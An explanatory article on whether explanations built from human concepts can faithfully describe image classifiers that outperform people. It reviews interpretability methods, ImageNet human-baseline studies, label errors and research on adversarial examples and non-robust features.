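# Can human-interpretable explanations describe image classifiers that outperform people?

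## What does it mean to explain an image classifier, and why might outperforming people make it harder?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes an image and outputs one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "European goldfinch" or "malignant tumour". Nearly all accurate classifiers are neural networks. Engineers give the network many labelled images, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until it outputs the right labels, without anyone writing rules about beaks or tumours. The result often works very well, but its makers cannot tell from those numbers why a particular photograph got a particular label. Explaining a classifier means giving that reason. The research field that tries to do this is called explainable AI or interpretability.

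Many methods for explaining image classifiers use concepts that people already have. Qi, Khorram and Li observed in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (2017) that people like explanations such as "this is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak". Such explanations seem reasonable for a classifier that works as we do but less well. Some classifiers, however, outperform people, meaning they score higher than a stated group of people on a stated task under the same scoring rule. A classifier that outperforms birders may identify a goldfinch by features that the birders don't use.

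### From pixels to "goldfinch"

An image classifier might be given a photograph of a European goldfinch, a small brown bird with a red face and a gold bar across a black wing. It receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, each made up of many small units, or "neurons". A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total, typically one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, each unit draws only on a small patch of the layer below. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score.

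Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which measures how wrong the output was on the training images and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It contains no instruction to find wings or eyes. Yet *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that units in InceptionV1, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, respond to recognisable things. Early layers respond to edges, somewhat later ones to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and still later ones to whole dog heads, which the network assembles from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, emphasises how surprising this is, since the training rewarded only correct labels.

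A feature is a property of the input that a model's internal activations respond to, whether or not people have a word for it. It need not sit in a single unit. InceptionV1 has one unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and his co-authors could find nothing that the three have in common. Researchers therefore often treat a feature as a direction. Write the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, a vector *a*. Each feature *i* has its own direction *W*ᵢ, and the state of the layer is roughly a weighted sum:

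*a* ≈ *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …

Here *x*ᵢ is the strength with which feature *i* is present in the image. A layer can hold more features than it has units if their directions are nearly at right angles, but this causes some interference between the features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this with very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They decided against defining a feature as a property that people can understand. A program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover a chemical structure that nobody understands at first, and they wanted the word "feature" to cover that case.

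A human concept is a category that people already use and can recognise in new images, such as "wheel" or "striped". In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He adds that the set of human concepts keeps changing, since nobody had the concept "smartphone" a hundred years ago.

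Some features match a human concept closely, as the curve detectors seem to, while others match less closely. For example, some units in InceptionV1 respond where fine detail on one side meets blur on the other, such as along the outline of a goldfinch against an out-of-focus hedge. Olah and his co-authors had not expected such a feature and found it confusing at first, but they could describe it in one sentence once they understood it.

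### Four explanations of one photograph

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each region of the image by its estimated effect on the output. One way to make it is to slide a grey patch across the photograph and record how far the goldfinch score drops at each position. Another is to calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel. For our photograph, the map might highlight the head and the wing, but the viewer would have to guess whether their colour, their shape, or some texture too fine to notice mattered. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a bird-identification app, about mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark about the heatmaps.

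Feature visualization produces a synthetic image. The researcher picks a unit that is highly active on the goldfinch photograph, starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to maximize that unit's activation. The result might be a field of black and gold bars. The image depends only on the unit, so it would look the same whichever bird had activated it. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes this method and attribution as the two main threads of interpretability research.

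The procedure also tends, if left unadjusted, to fill the image with very fine patterns that units respond to strongly but people often cannot see. Explainable Intelligent Systems notes that researchers adjust the procedure to suppress these patterns because the pictures are then easier to read. The resulting pictures may therefore leave out the very patterns that the network responds to and people do not.

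A concept score starts with a human concept chosen in advance. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Been Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Suppose the concept is "gold wing bar". The researcher runs photographs with and without one through the classifier and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is the concept vector *c*. The researcher checks whether our photograph's goldfinch score rises when its activations move slightly in the direction of *c*. The TCAV score is the share of all goldfinch training photographs for which it does, and the researcher compares that share with the shares obtained using random sets of images.

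*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a test in which TCAV did far better than attribution maps. Kim's team used pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, with the name printed underneath, to produce one classifier that relied on the object and another that relied on the caption. Fifty people then had to tell from an explanation which was which. With attribution maps 52% got it right, which is about chance, while with TCAV scores they were almost always right. But "object" and "caption" are both human concepts, and the right answer was certain to be one of them. TCAV can fail without that guarantee, because it needs example images of every concept it tests and so, as Freiesleben points out, cannot discover non-human concepts. It also cannot always tell neighbouring concepts apart. If every wing bar in the example set is gold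 and nothing else is, the vector TCAV learns for "wing bar" may stand for "gold".

The last approach replaces the network with a simpler model that gives nearly the same output. Some methods fit a small linear model that holds only for images close to a given one. Qi and his co-authors instead attached a module to a late layer of a bird classifier and trained it to compress that layer into a few numbers whose weighted sum reproduces the network's score for one species. For a photograph of a European goldfinch, two of these numbers mattered most. One contributed 63.1 to the score, and its heatmap highlighted the golden feathers. The other contributed 15.2, and its heatmap highlighted the red forehead. People looking at the heatmaps supplied the names "golden feather" and "red forehead".

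The team chose not to train on human concepts because they had in mind tasks in which people have no expertise. They also noticed that a stand-in could match the network perfectly and still explain nothing if it used a single number that copied the network's goldfinch score.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. If a network labels a photo "goldfinch", the explanation "red face, gold wing bar" would convince a birder even if the network had relied on the thistle the bird was sitting on.

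Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, make the same distinction between the actual reasons for a decision and good reasons for it, and complain that their field often rewards the latter. Recent evaluations still do this. *CBX-Bench* (2026) has AI models grade lists of concepts on criteria such as relevance to the image and diversity. In the user study in *Concepts from Representations* (2026), people rated whether the concepts "faithfully describe the image", rather than the model. Testing for faithfulness is harder when the model's categories may not match ours, and needs a separate section.

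### The argument that human concepts must fall short

The worry about superhuman classifiers comes down to three steps:

1. The classifier is right about some images where people are wrong.
2. It must therefore use information or categories that people do not use.
3. An explanation in human concepts must therefore omit or misdescribe what makes the classifier better.

The conclusion is compatible with "red face, gold wing bar" being a good explanation of most goldfinch decisions. The residual is the part of a model's behaviour that an explanation doesn't account for. If human concepts account for the decision on nineteen photographs out of twenty, and people also label those nineteen correctly, then the classifier's whole advantage over people is in the residual. A high average score for the explanation therefore would not refute the argument.

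Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a similar argument in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and they expect superhuman machines to widen the gap: "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't." They propose coining new words for the machines' concepts.

The quoted sentence's step from "right where people are wrong" to "uses something people do not" fails if the classifier's advantage comes from memory, patience or consistency. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any person, yet it uses no concept that a schoolchild lacks. Similarly, a person identifying birds from a list of several hundred species may forget which sparrow has the streaked breast, start skimming by the thousandth photograph, or give the same bird different names on different days. A classifier that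 used only the cues in her field guide, but applied them without lapses, would outscore her. A list of those cues and their weights could then be the whole explanation. Researchers could test for this by giving people the field guide, unlimited time and a second look, then measuring how much of the gap closes.

Freiesleben illustrates the cues a classifier might use with a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It might go by the shape that defines a sweater, by pleats and shoelaces (which people also use), by a fine knit texture that is highly predictive but that people ignore, or by accidents of the dataset such as background. He thinks networks use all of these, and speculates that useful concepts that people don't use far outnumber those they do. But for the argument to hold, unfamiliar cues like the knit texture must be what lets a classifier get the difficult images right, not just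 some of the cues it uses.

Others expect the gap in concepts to close by itself. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the hypothesis that all neural systems arrive at the same concepts at sufficient scale. If so, concepts that people and machines do not share should matter less as models grow. Hewitt and his co-authors reject this. Whether features become alien to people once a model outperforms them is an empirical question.

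Even if the classifier uses a category that people lack, the last step fails if people can perceive the category once someone points it out, or can learn it. The detail-against-blur feature is a modest example of a category people can perceive once it is pointed out. As evidence that people can learn new categories, Hewitt's team cites work on AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person. Researchers extracted concepts from it that human players did not have and taught them to four grandmasters, each with a world championship title of some kind. Once people have learned a category well enough to recognise it in new cases, it is a human concept by definition, so the argument's conclusion can apply only to the current human vocabulary. Hewitt and his co-authors also concede that a long and cumbersome description in existing words might work without a new word.

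Of the 20 Merlin users, 14 said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds. They knew that the app might rely on different features from those expert birders use, but this did not bother them much. One liked the idea that it could "call attention towards things that people did not really think of before". But they were looking at mock-ups, and wanting to learn a feature doesn't show that one can. Freiesleben and König think it questionable whether people will ever understand the "concepts" of these models. The grandmasters are better evidence that people can learn from a model, but they were about the best-placed people to do so, and everything in a chess position is visible. People might not be able to learn a feature such as a texture too fine to see.

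## In what sense do image classifiers outperform people?

The argument that human concepts must fall short starts from images that a classifier gets right and people get wrong. The number of such images depends on who the people are, which images they look at, and who decides the right answer. The best-known claims that classifiers outperform people concern the part of ImageNet used in a yearly competition that began in 2010. Entrants trained their classifiers on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and then used them to label 100,000 new photographs. The labels include "cowboy boot" and "hook", and 118 of them are dog breeds.

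Top-1 accuracy is the share of images where the classifier's first guess matches the recorded label. Top-5 accuracy is the share where any of its top five guesses matches the label. The competition ranked entrants by top-5 error, the share of images where none of the five guesses matches the label.

### Where the human baseline came from

GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from Google, won the 2014 competition with a top-5 error of 6.7%. People also make errors on this test, and Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, explained how the labelling contributes to them. To fill the class "Border Terrier", the organisers searched the web for that phrase and then asked people only whether each result showed a Border Terrier. A person who takes the test has to choose among 1,000 labels, which the labellers never had to do. A photograph with several objects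 usually got the label of whichever search had found it, and the person taking the test has to guess which search that was.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the competition's official history, compares people with GoogLeNet. Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford, worked on the comparison. Each participant saw a photograph next to a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 sample photographs for each class, and selected up to five classes. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know that the right class was on the list, so the team relied on two people who had practised.

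One of the two people tested in 2014 practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, at about one a minute. This person's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%, against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. GoogLeNet was therefore slightly worse than the first person but made about half as many errors as the second. The first person's 5.1% became the standard figure for human performance on ImageNet.

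Five months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft Research reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, to their knowledge the first result below the human figure of 5.1%. The margin was thin. The person had made 76 errors on 1,500 images, which is compatible with a true error rate between roughly 4% and 6%. The 4.94% also came from combining the outputs of six networks, while the best single network had an error of 5.71%.

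People would gain from combining their answers too. On the 204 images that both of Russakovsky's annotators labelled, at least one was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%. The 2.4% is optimistic, since someone would have to decide which annotator to believe.

Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Their system made no top-5 errors in 113 of the classes, but it missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights. They thought algorithms could do better than people on fine-grained classes, such as the coucal (a bird), the komondor (a dog) and the yellow lady's slipper (a flower). Most people can see that a komondor is a dog, but few know its breed.

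### Knowing more classes and seeing more

The komondor example suggests two ways a classifier can be right where a person is wrong. The person may see everything she needs but not know the class, or not think of it. Or the classifier may extract information from the pixels that she can't see even when told where to look. The classifier detects more than the person only in the second case.

The 2014 test gives some idea of which was more common, because the person and GoogLeNet labelled the same 1,500 images. GoogLeNet made 102 errors and the person 76. They shared 30 of these, which leaves 72 images where only GoogLeNet failed and 46 where only the person did:

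| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 1,352 | 72 |
| **Person wrong** | 46 | 30 |

GoogLeNet correctly classified 46 images that the person got wrong, even though it made more errors overall. It could have overtaken the person without adding to those 46, by correcting its errors on 27 of the 72 images that only the person got right. A classifier that passes a person on the total score may therefore only have stopped making mistakes that the person never made. This makes the total score a poor guide to whether a classifier uses anything that people don't.

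Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors by hand. Of the person's 76 errors, 28 came from confusing similar classes, especially breeds of dog and species of monkey, snake or bird. Another 18 happened because the person had forgotten, or never noticed, that the right class was on the list. Four more came from having too few examples. For instance, someone who sees a black dog in all 13 sample photographs of a kelpie may wrongly rule out a brown one.

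GoogLeNet confused similar classes on only seven images. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on the stem of a flower or a quill in someone's hand, accounted for 22 of its errors and none of the person's. Photographs with colour filters accounted for 13 more, and paintings, plush toys and other abstract representations for about six.

Russakovsky's team counted these types over all the errors, including the 30 images that both got wrong, so they only roughly describe the 46 and the 72 images that just one got wrong. But about two thirds of the person's errors had to do with knowing the classes. The clearest cases are the 18 errors where the person forgot a class, since it was usually obvious that the class applied once someone pointed it out. The person was better where ordinary eyesight mattered, as with the ant and the quill. The team expected that experts would confuse similar animals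 far less often, and that more practice would prevent much of the forgetting.

### What happened when people had more practice

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, gave people that practice and also changed the scoring. They objected that top-5 accuracy can hide a failure to make hard distinctions. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a classifier that cannot tell them apart can list all five and be marked correct on every turtle image. Top-1 accuracy can be too strict. One photograph is labeled "picket fence", although the fence is in the background behind people in a gown and a suit, so anyone who answers "gown" gets no credit.

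The team therefore used multi-label accuracy, the share of images where the first guess is any label that reviewers judged valid. To find the valid labels, three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 classifiers had made on about 40,000 photographs, and marked each prediction right or wrong. About 18% of the photographs in the original test collection had more than one valid label.

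Five of the researchers then took the test themselves. They practised on 3,000 images, with special drills on terriers, monkeys, marmots and other groups they found hard. They wrote a guide with entries on 431 classes, and during the test they could look at 100 sample photographs of every class. They spent between a couple of seconds and 40 minutes on each image.

The best of the five people scored 97.3%, and the best classifier, a network first trained on a billion Instagram photographs, scored 95.5%. All five scored 3 to 9 percentage points higher than the classifiers of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Those claims did not hold up once people had more practice and the scoring was fairer.

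The gap was larger on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where the five people scored between 97.0% and 99.1% and the best classifier scored 95.0%. People found animals harder. All five misclassified ten of the test photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 classifiers misclassified 27 photographs, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

Half of the 2,000 test images came from ImageNetV2, a second collection that other researchers built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. People's scores on the two halves differed by no more than one point. The classifiers that Shankar and colleagues tested scored between 5 and 8 points lower on the ImageNetV2 half, where the best of them fell to 89.6%. The new photographs can't have been harder in general, or people would have done worse on them too. So part of a classifier's ImageNet score seems to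 depend on peculiarities of the original set of photographs.

Two years later, classifiers passed the best of the five. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every apparent mistake that two new classifiers made on 20,000 images. One of the classifiers, ViT-3B, made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewers decided that 298 of these were not clear mistakes, because the classifier's answer was right, the image was unclear, or the recorded label was wrong. The title refers to a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which was recorded as "dough" and which the classifier labelled "bagel".

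The panel then compared the classifiers with the best person from 2020 on the 1,000 original ImageNet photographs in that earlier test. These are the multi-label accuracies after the corrections:

| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Greedy Soups, the better of the two classifiers, was right on about 12 more images than the person, and its whole lead came from the organisms. Objects make up 59% of the classes, so these percentages come to roughly 19 errors for the person and 7 for the classifier on organisms, and 6 for the person and 7 for the classifier on objects. This lead may be slightly overstated, because the panel re-examined the classifiers' apparent mistakes but not the person's.

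A classifier can outperform the best available person on ImageNet and still make mistakes that hardly anyone would make. The panel called a mistake "major" if it would be obvious to anyone who understood the classes, as when ViT-3B labelled a piece of dough "jigsaw puzzle". About 41% of that classifier's remaining 378 mistakes were major.

### Classifiers also reproduce the labelling

The corrections in these studies covered only part of ImageNet. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images of the validation set, the public collection on which researchers usually report accuracy. They found that about 12% of the recorded labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label, almost twice the share that Shankar's team had found,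 partly because the annotators at first tried to label every object they could.

EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.3% by the old labels and 91.4% by the new ones. One would expect a larger gain, since some of a very accurate classifier's correct answers must have counted as errors under the old labels. Of the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class, 43,964 have a valid old label. Someone who never named a wrong object, and who always chose the old label when it was valid, would therefore score 91.4% by the old labels. EVA-02 scored practically the same, although it named a wrong object in about 9% of the images.

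EVA-02 made up the difference on images with wrong labels, where it often gave the same wrong label as the dataset. The published percentages imply that it did this on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 such images. Some of these matches may be ordinary mistakes, since a classifier may also misidentify a snake that the original labellers misidentified. But EVA-02 was trained on photographs that came from the same searches and yes-or-no checks, and it presumably learned some of the labelling errors they tend to produce.

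The same seems to happen when the recorded label is only one of several valid ones. The published figures again imply that EVA-02's first guess on those images was the recorded label at least 87% of the time. An arbitrary choice between the valid labels would match it at most half the time. Part of the explanation must be that the recorded object is often the most prominent one, though Volkov's team warns that often it isn't. They also marked the objects that a person notices immediately, so one could count how often a classifier gives the recorded label when people notice something else first. A classifier that answers "picket fence" for the couple in formal clothes scores a point that a sensible person would lose, but not because it sees better.

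Multimodal language models, which power chatbots that accept pictures, behave differently. They depend less on ImageNet's labels because they learn mostly from other data. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 5.1 points higher with the new labels. It was far behind EVA-02 on images whose recorded label was valid (81% against 97%), but ahead on images whose recorded label was wrong (44% against 34%). This is what one would expect if part of EVA-02's usual lead came from fitting the labelling procedure. However, the annotators could see other language models' predictions while they checked their work, which may have tilted the new labels towards answers that such models give.

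In an earlier study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, the same group (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 625 of the classes, with gains of up to 10.8 points for language models and none for EVA-02. They also asked their trained annotators to review images to which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had given a different label. The annotators saw all the candidate labels without knowing the source of each. In about half of these cases, they replaced their own label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it.

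So GPT-4o had been right about many images where trained people were wrong or had missed something. But the people agreed once they saw its answer, so they could see what was in the photograph and had either overlooked it or not thought of the class. Neither study measured people's accuracy against the new labels, so the two studies don't show which models outperform people.

### Could ImageNet show that a classifier sees more?

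Since 2022, the best classifiers have outperformed the best of five well-prepared researchers on ImageNet by about one image in a hundred. This advantage comes entirely from images of animals and other organisms, whose labels are also the least reliable. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick had ecologists check the 13,450 validation images of wild animals. They found that 12% had the wrong label, including more than 90% in some classes. Multi-label scoring removes some of these errors, but the reviewers who decided which labels were valid were not ecologists, and neither was the top-scoring researcher.

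Another limit of multi-label scoring is that it counts an answer as right only if human reviewers accepted it after looking at the photograph. If a classifier identified a species correctly from a sign that no person could see, the reviewers would have no reason to accept its answer unless the recorded label happened to agree. The score can show that classifiers know more classes than people do, or forget fewer of them, but it is badly suited to showing that they detect visual details people can't.

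Reviewers sometimes used evidence from outside the photograph. ViT-3B labelled one yellow car "taxi cab", although only the colour suggested a taxi. Vasudevan and colleagues identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate, so the classifier was right. But anyone who lived there might have recognised the car at once, so this looks like another case of the classifier knowing more. Volkov's team found that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same to non-experts. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. Under the old labels, a herpetologist who recognised the sidewinder would have scored lower on that image than a classifier that repeated the error.

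Photographs of dogs are the most promising place to look for evidence that classifiers see better than people. Their labels come from descriptions posted with the photographs, often by the dog's owner, who knew the breed without having to judge it from the picture. Shankar's team considered these labels high quality. All five people mislabeled ten photographs, and eight of those were labeled correctly by at least one of the 72 classifiers. Perhaps those classifiers used something about the dogs that people can't see. But with 72 classifiers and only a few plausible breeds for each dog, some would have been right by luck. The researchers also noted that a photograph alone may not be enough to label a mixed-breed dog.

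People who know dogs well might also have recognised them. For the hardest labels, the team consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience, but she did not take the test. A fair test of whether a classifier can get more from an image than people can would compare it with experts like her, and would take the correct answers from a source other than the image, such as a pedigree or a laboratory result. Some medical datasets have such answers, and on a few of them classifiers do tasks that no expert can do.

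## What do classifiers use in images that people do not?

A classifier that does a medical task no expert can do must use something in the image that experts do not, but its accuracy does not show what. Researchers have learned more about such cues by altering ordinary photographs and recording which alterations change a classifier's output.

There are at least three reasons why a person might not use a cue. It may be too faint to see, like a difference of one brightness level between neighbouring pixels. The person may see it but ignore it, as a birder ignores the thistle under a goldfinch. Or the useful information may be spread over thousands of cues, each almost worthless by itself, which are too many for anyone to keep in mind. An explanation in human concepts can include the thistle, but it is less clear how it could describe a faint pattern or a sum of thousands of weak cues.

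### Training on images that look mislabelled

Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to make a classifier fail. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case. A network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern, the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although people cannot tell the two pictures apart. Researchers find such a pattern by calculating how each pixel affects the gibbon score and shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it.

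In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the added patterns contain information that helps classify ordinary photographs. For some years before that, the usual view was that networks made these errors because they had picked up accidental quirks of their training images.

Their definitions are easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose the label *y* is +1 for a goldfinch and −1 for any other bird. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all the images. This is broader than the sense of "feature" used so far, since no network needs to respond to it. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

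E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all images. "Amount of gold on the wing" is useful if it tends to be above average in goldfinches and below average in other birds. A feature is robustly useful if it stays correlated with the label even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

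The adversary must choose δ from a fixed set, such as all changes that shift each pixel by at most a few brightness levels. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary photographs, but an adversary can cancel or reverse it with changes that people hardly notice. Standard training optimizes a network only to predict the label, so it does not favor robust features.

Ilyas's team tested whether such features exist in real photographs by building training sets that look mislabelled. They took each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a wrong class for it. They altered the pixels slightly until a standard network output that class, and recorded it as the label. A picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct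 labels.

In one version they picked the wrong class at random. In another they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". A network that learned the visible content of those pictures would learn that dogs are called cats, and would then get the ordinary test photographs wrong. The team repeated both versions with a reduced form of ImageNet. These are the accuracies on the ordinary test photographs:

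| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A network whose only training images labelled "cat" were altered pictures of dogs could still recognise many real cats, so the alterations must have added something to the dog pictures that pictures of real cats also contain.

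In a published response, Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random version could come from visible features that the alterations had strengthened. The fixed rule avoids this problem because its visible features point to the wrong answer. In another response, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can learn nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are just errors, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

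The experiment shows that non-robust features are enough for 43.7% accuracy when a network has nothing better to learn from, but not how much a normally trained network depends on them for its 95.3%. The team still concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations "that are both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They added that methods which force an explanation to look sensible to people hide some of what the model uses. An example would be the adjustments researchers make to feature visualizations to remove fine patterns.

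### Ten thousand weak cues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by much the same group, gives a simple mathematical model in which a classifier is very accurate even though none of its cues is worth naming. The numbers below are chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose every image provides 10,000 independent cues. Each cue is a number that averages +0.02 for a goldfinch and −0.02 for any other bird, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who looks at only one cue, and answers "goldfinch" whenever it is positive, is right 50.8% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

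If a classifier averages all 10,000 cues, the shift stays at 0.02 because every cue has it. The noise mostly cancels out, and its standard deviation falls to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. This puts the average two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

An adversary can undo this by moving every cue 0.04 towards the wrong class. The shift is a twenty-fifth of the noise in each cue, so nobody would notice it by looking at one cue. But the average for a goldfinch moves from +0.02 to −0.02, two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy drops to 2.3%.

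Tsipras's team also included one strong cue, valued at +1 or −1, which indicates the true class 95% of the time. We can think of it as the bird's overall shape. A person who goes by shape alone scores 95%, and changing the cue by 0.04 doesn't affect her answers. The classifier that averages the weak cues beats her by almost three percentage points, but it fails against the adversary. The team proved that, in their model, any classifier that scores at least 99% on unaltered images scores at most 19% once an adversary may move each cue by twice its shift.

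They suggest that models may be more accurate than people on some benchmarks because the models use brittle features that human vision disregards. But the comparisons they cite include the early ImageNet ones, where most human errors came from not knowing or not remembering the classes. The model shows how a classifier could outperform people by using brittle cues, but not whether any real classifier does. One could test this by training a second network to ignore non-robust features and checking whether it loses accuracy mainly on the images that people get wrong.

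Real photographs also differ from the model because their cues are not independent. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so 10,000 pixels contain far fewer than 10,000 separate pieces of evidence. Still, Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The classifiers gave some weight even to pixels that had very little to do with the right answer, and adding more of these pixels made the classifier more accurate but easier to fool.

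### Could the cues be ordinary ones that overlap?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival account in which many weak influences add up inside the network. It builds on the interference Elhage and colleagues found in layers with more features than units. Activating one feature slightly activates others whose directions are not quite at right angles to its own. Ordinary images activate only a few features at once, so this interference stays small.

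An adversary can strongly activate "gibbon" by adding a pattern that weakly activates many features that each overlap with it slightly. If 1,000 features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.02, and the pattern activates each of them by 0.05, each feature contributes only 0.001 to "gibbon", but together they contribute 1. The pattern looks like noise to us because the features have nothing in common apart from overlapping with "gibbon".

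On this account, the features could all be ordinary, such as fur, leaves and wheels. The network would mistake the panda for a gibbon because it packs its features too tightly, not because it has found a sign of gibbons that people don't recognise. Gorton and Lewis apply the same account to the mislabelled training sets. They think the altered pictures teach a new network something because they contain mixtures of features that are useful in ordinary photographs.

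Their evidence comes partly from very small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Changing the data so that the features overlapped more generally made the networks easier to fool, and training the networks to resist adversarial examples reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, ResNet18, the researchers could test only the effect of this training, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately when the classifier was harder to fool, as one would expect if its features overlapped less.

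That is suggestive, but nobody can yet measure overlap directly in a real classifier, let alone change it and see what happens. The account also has to explain why networks of several different designs learned from the mislabelled pictures. If the useful part of the pattern depends on how one network's features overlap, separately trained networks would need to have features that overlap in similar ways. They may well, but until someone shows it, the experiment by Ilyas's team leaves open whether networks use features we lack or familiar ones in an unfamiliar arrangement.

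### Texture, fine detail and backgrounds

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. They showed networks and people pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly classified this picture as a cat, while the networks tended to classify it as an elephant. For several years this was a standard example of how differently networks and people classify images.

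Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the claim that convolutional networks favour texture over shape. A forced choice between conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, but not how much it relies on the other. The team instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in images and measured how well people and networks could still classify them. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, the form of small parts of the image, though more recent designs and training methods reduced that reliance considerably. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture, so findings from ImageNet may not apply to those fields.

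A network's design can change which cues it uses with hardly any effect on its accuracy. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) compared a convolutional network with one that uses self-attention, which lets every part of the image affect how the network processes every other part. The networks' top-1 accuracies on ImageNet were almost equal, at 86.3% and 86.6%, but on pictures with conflicting textures the self-attention network had a shape bias of 46.9%, against 41.7% for the convolutional one.

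Very fine detail is a better candidate for something that people can't use. It consists of high spatial frequencies, meaning brightness that alternates over very short distances. The human eye is bad at detecting them, so the JPEG format saves space by storing them less precisely. A network receives each pixel as a number, so its input includes even small differences between neighbouring pixels.

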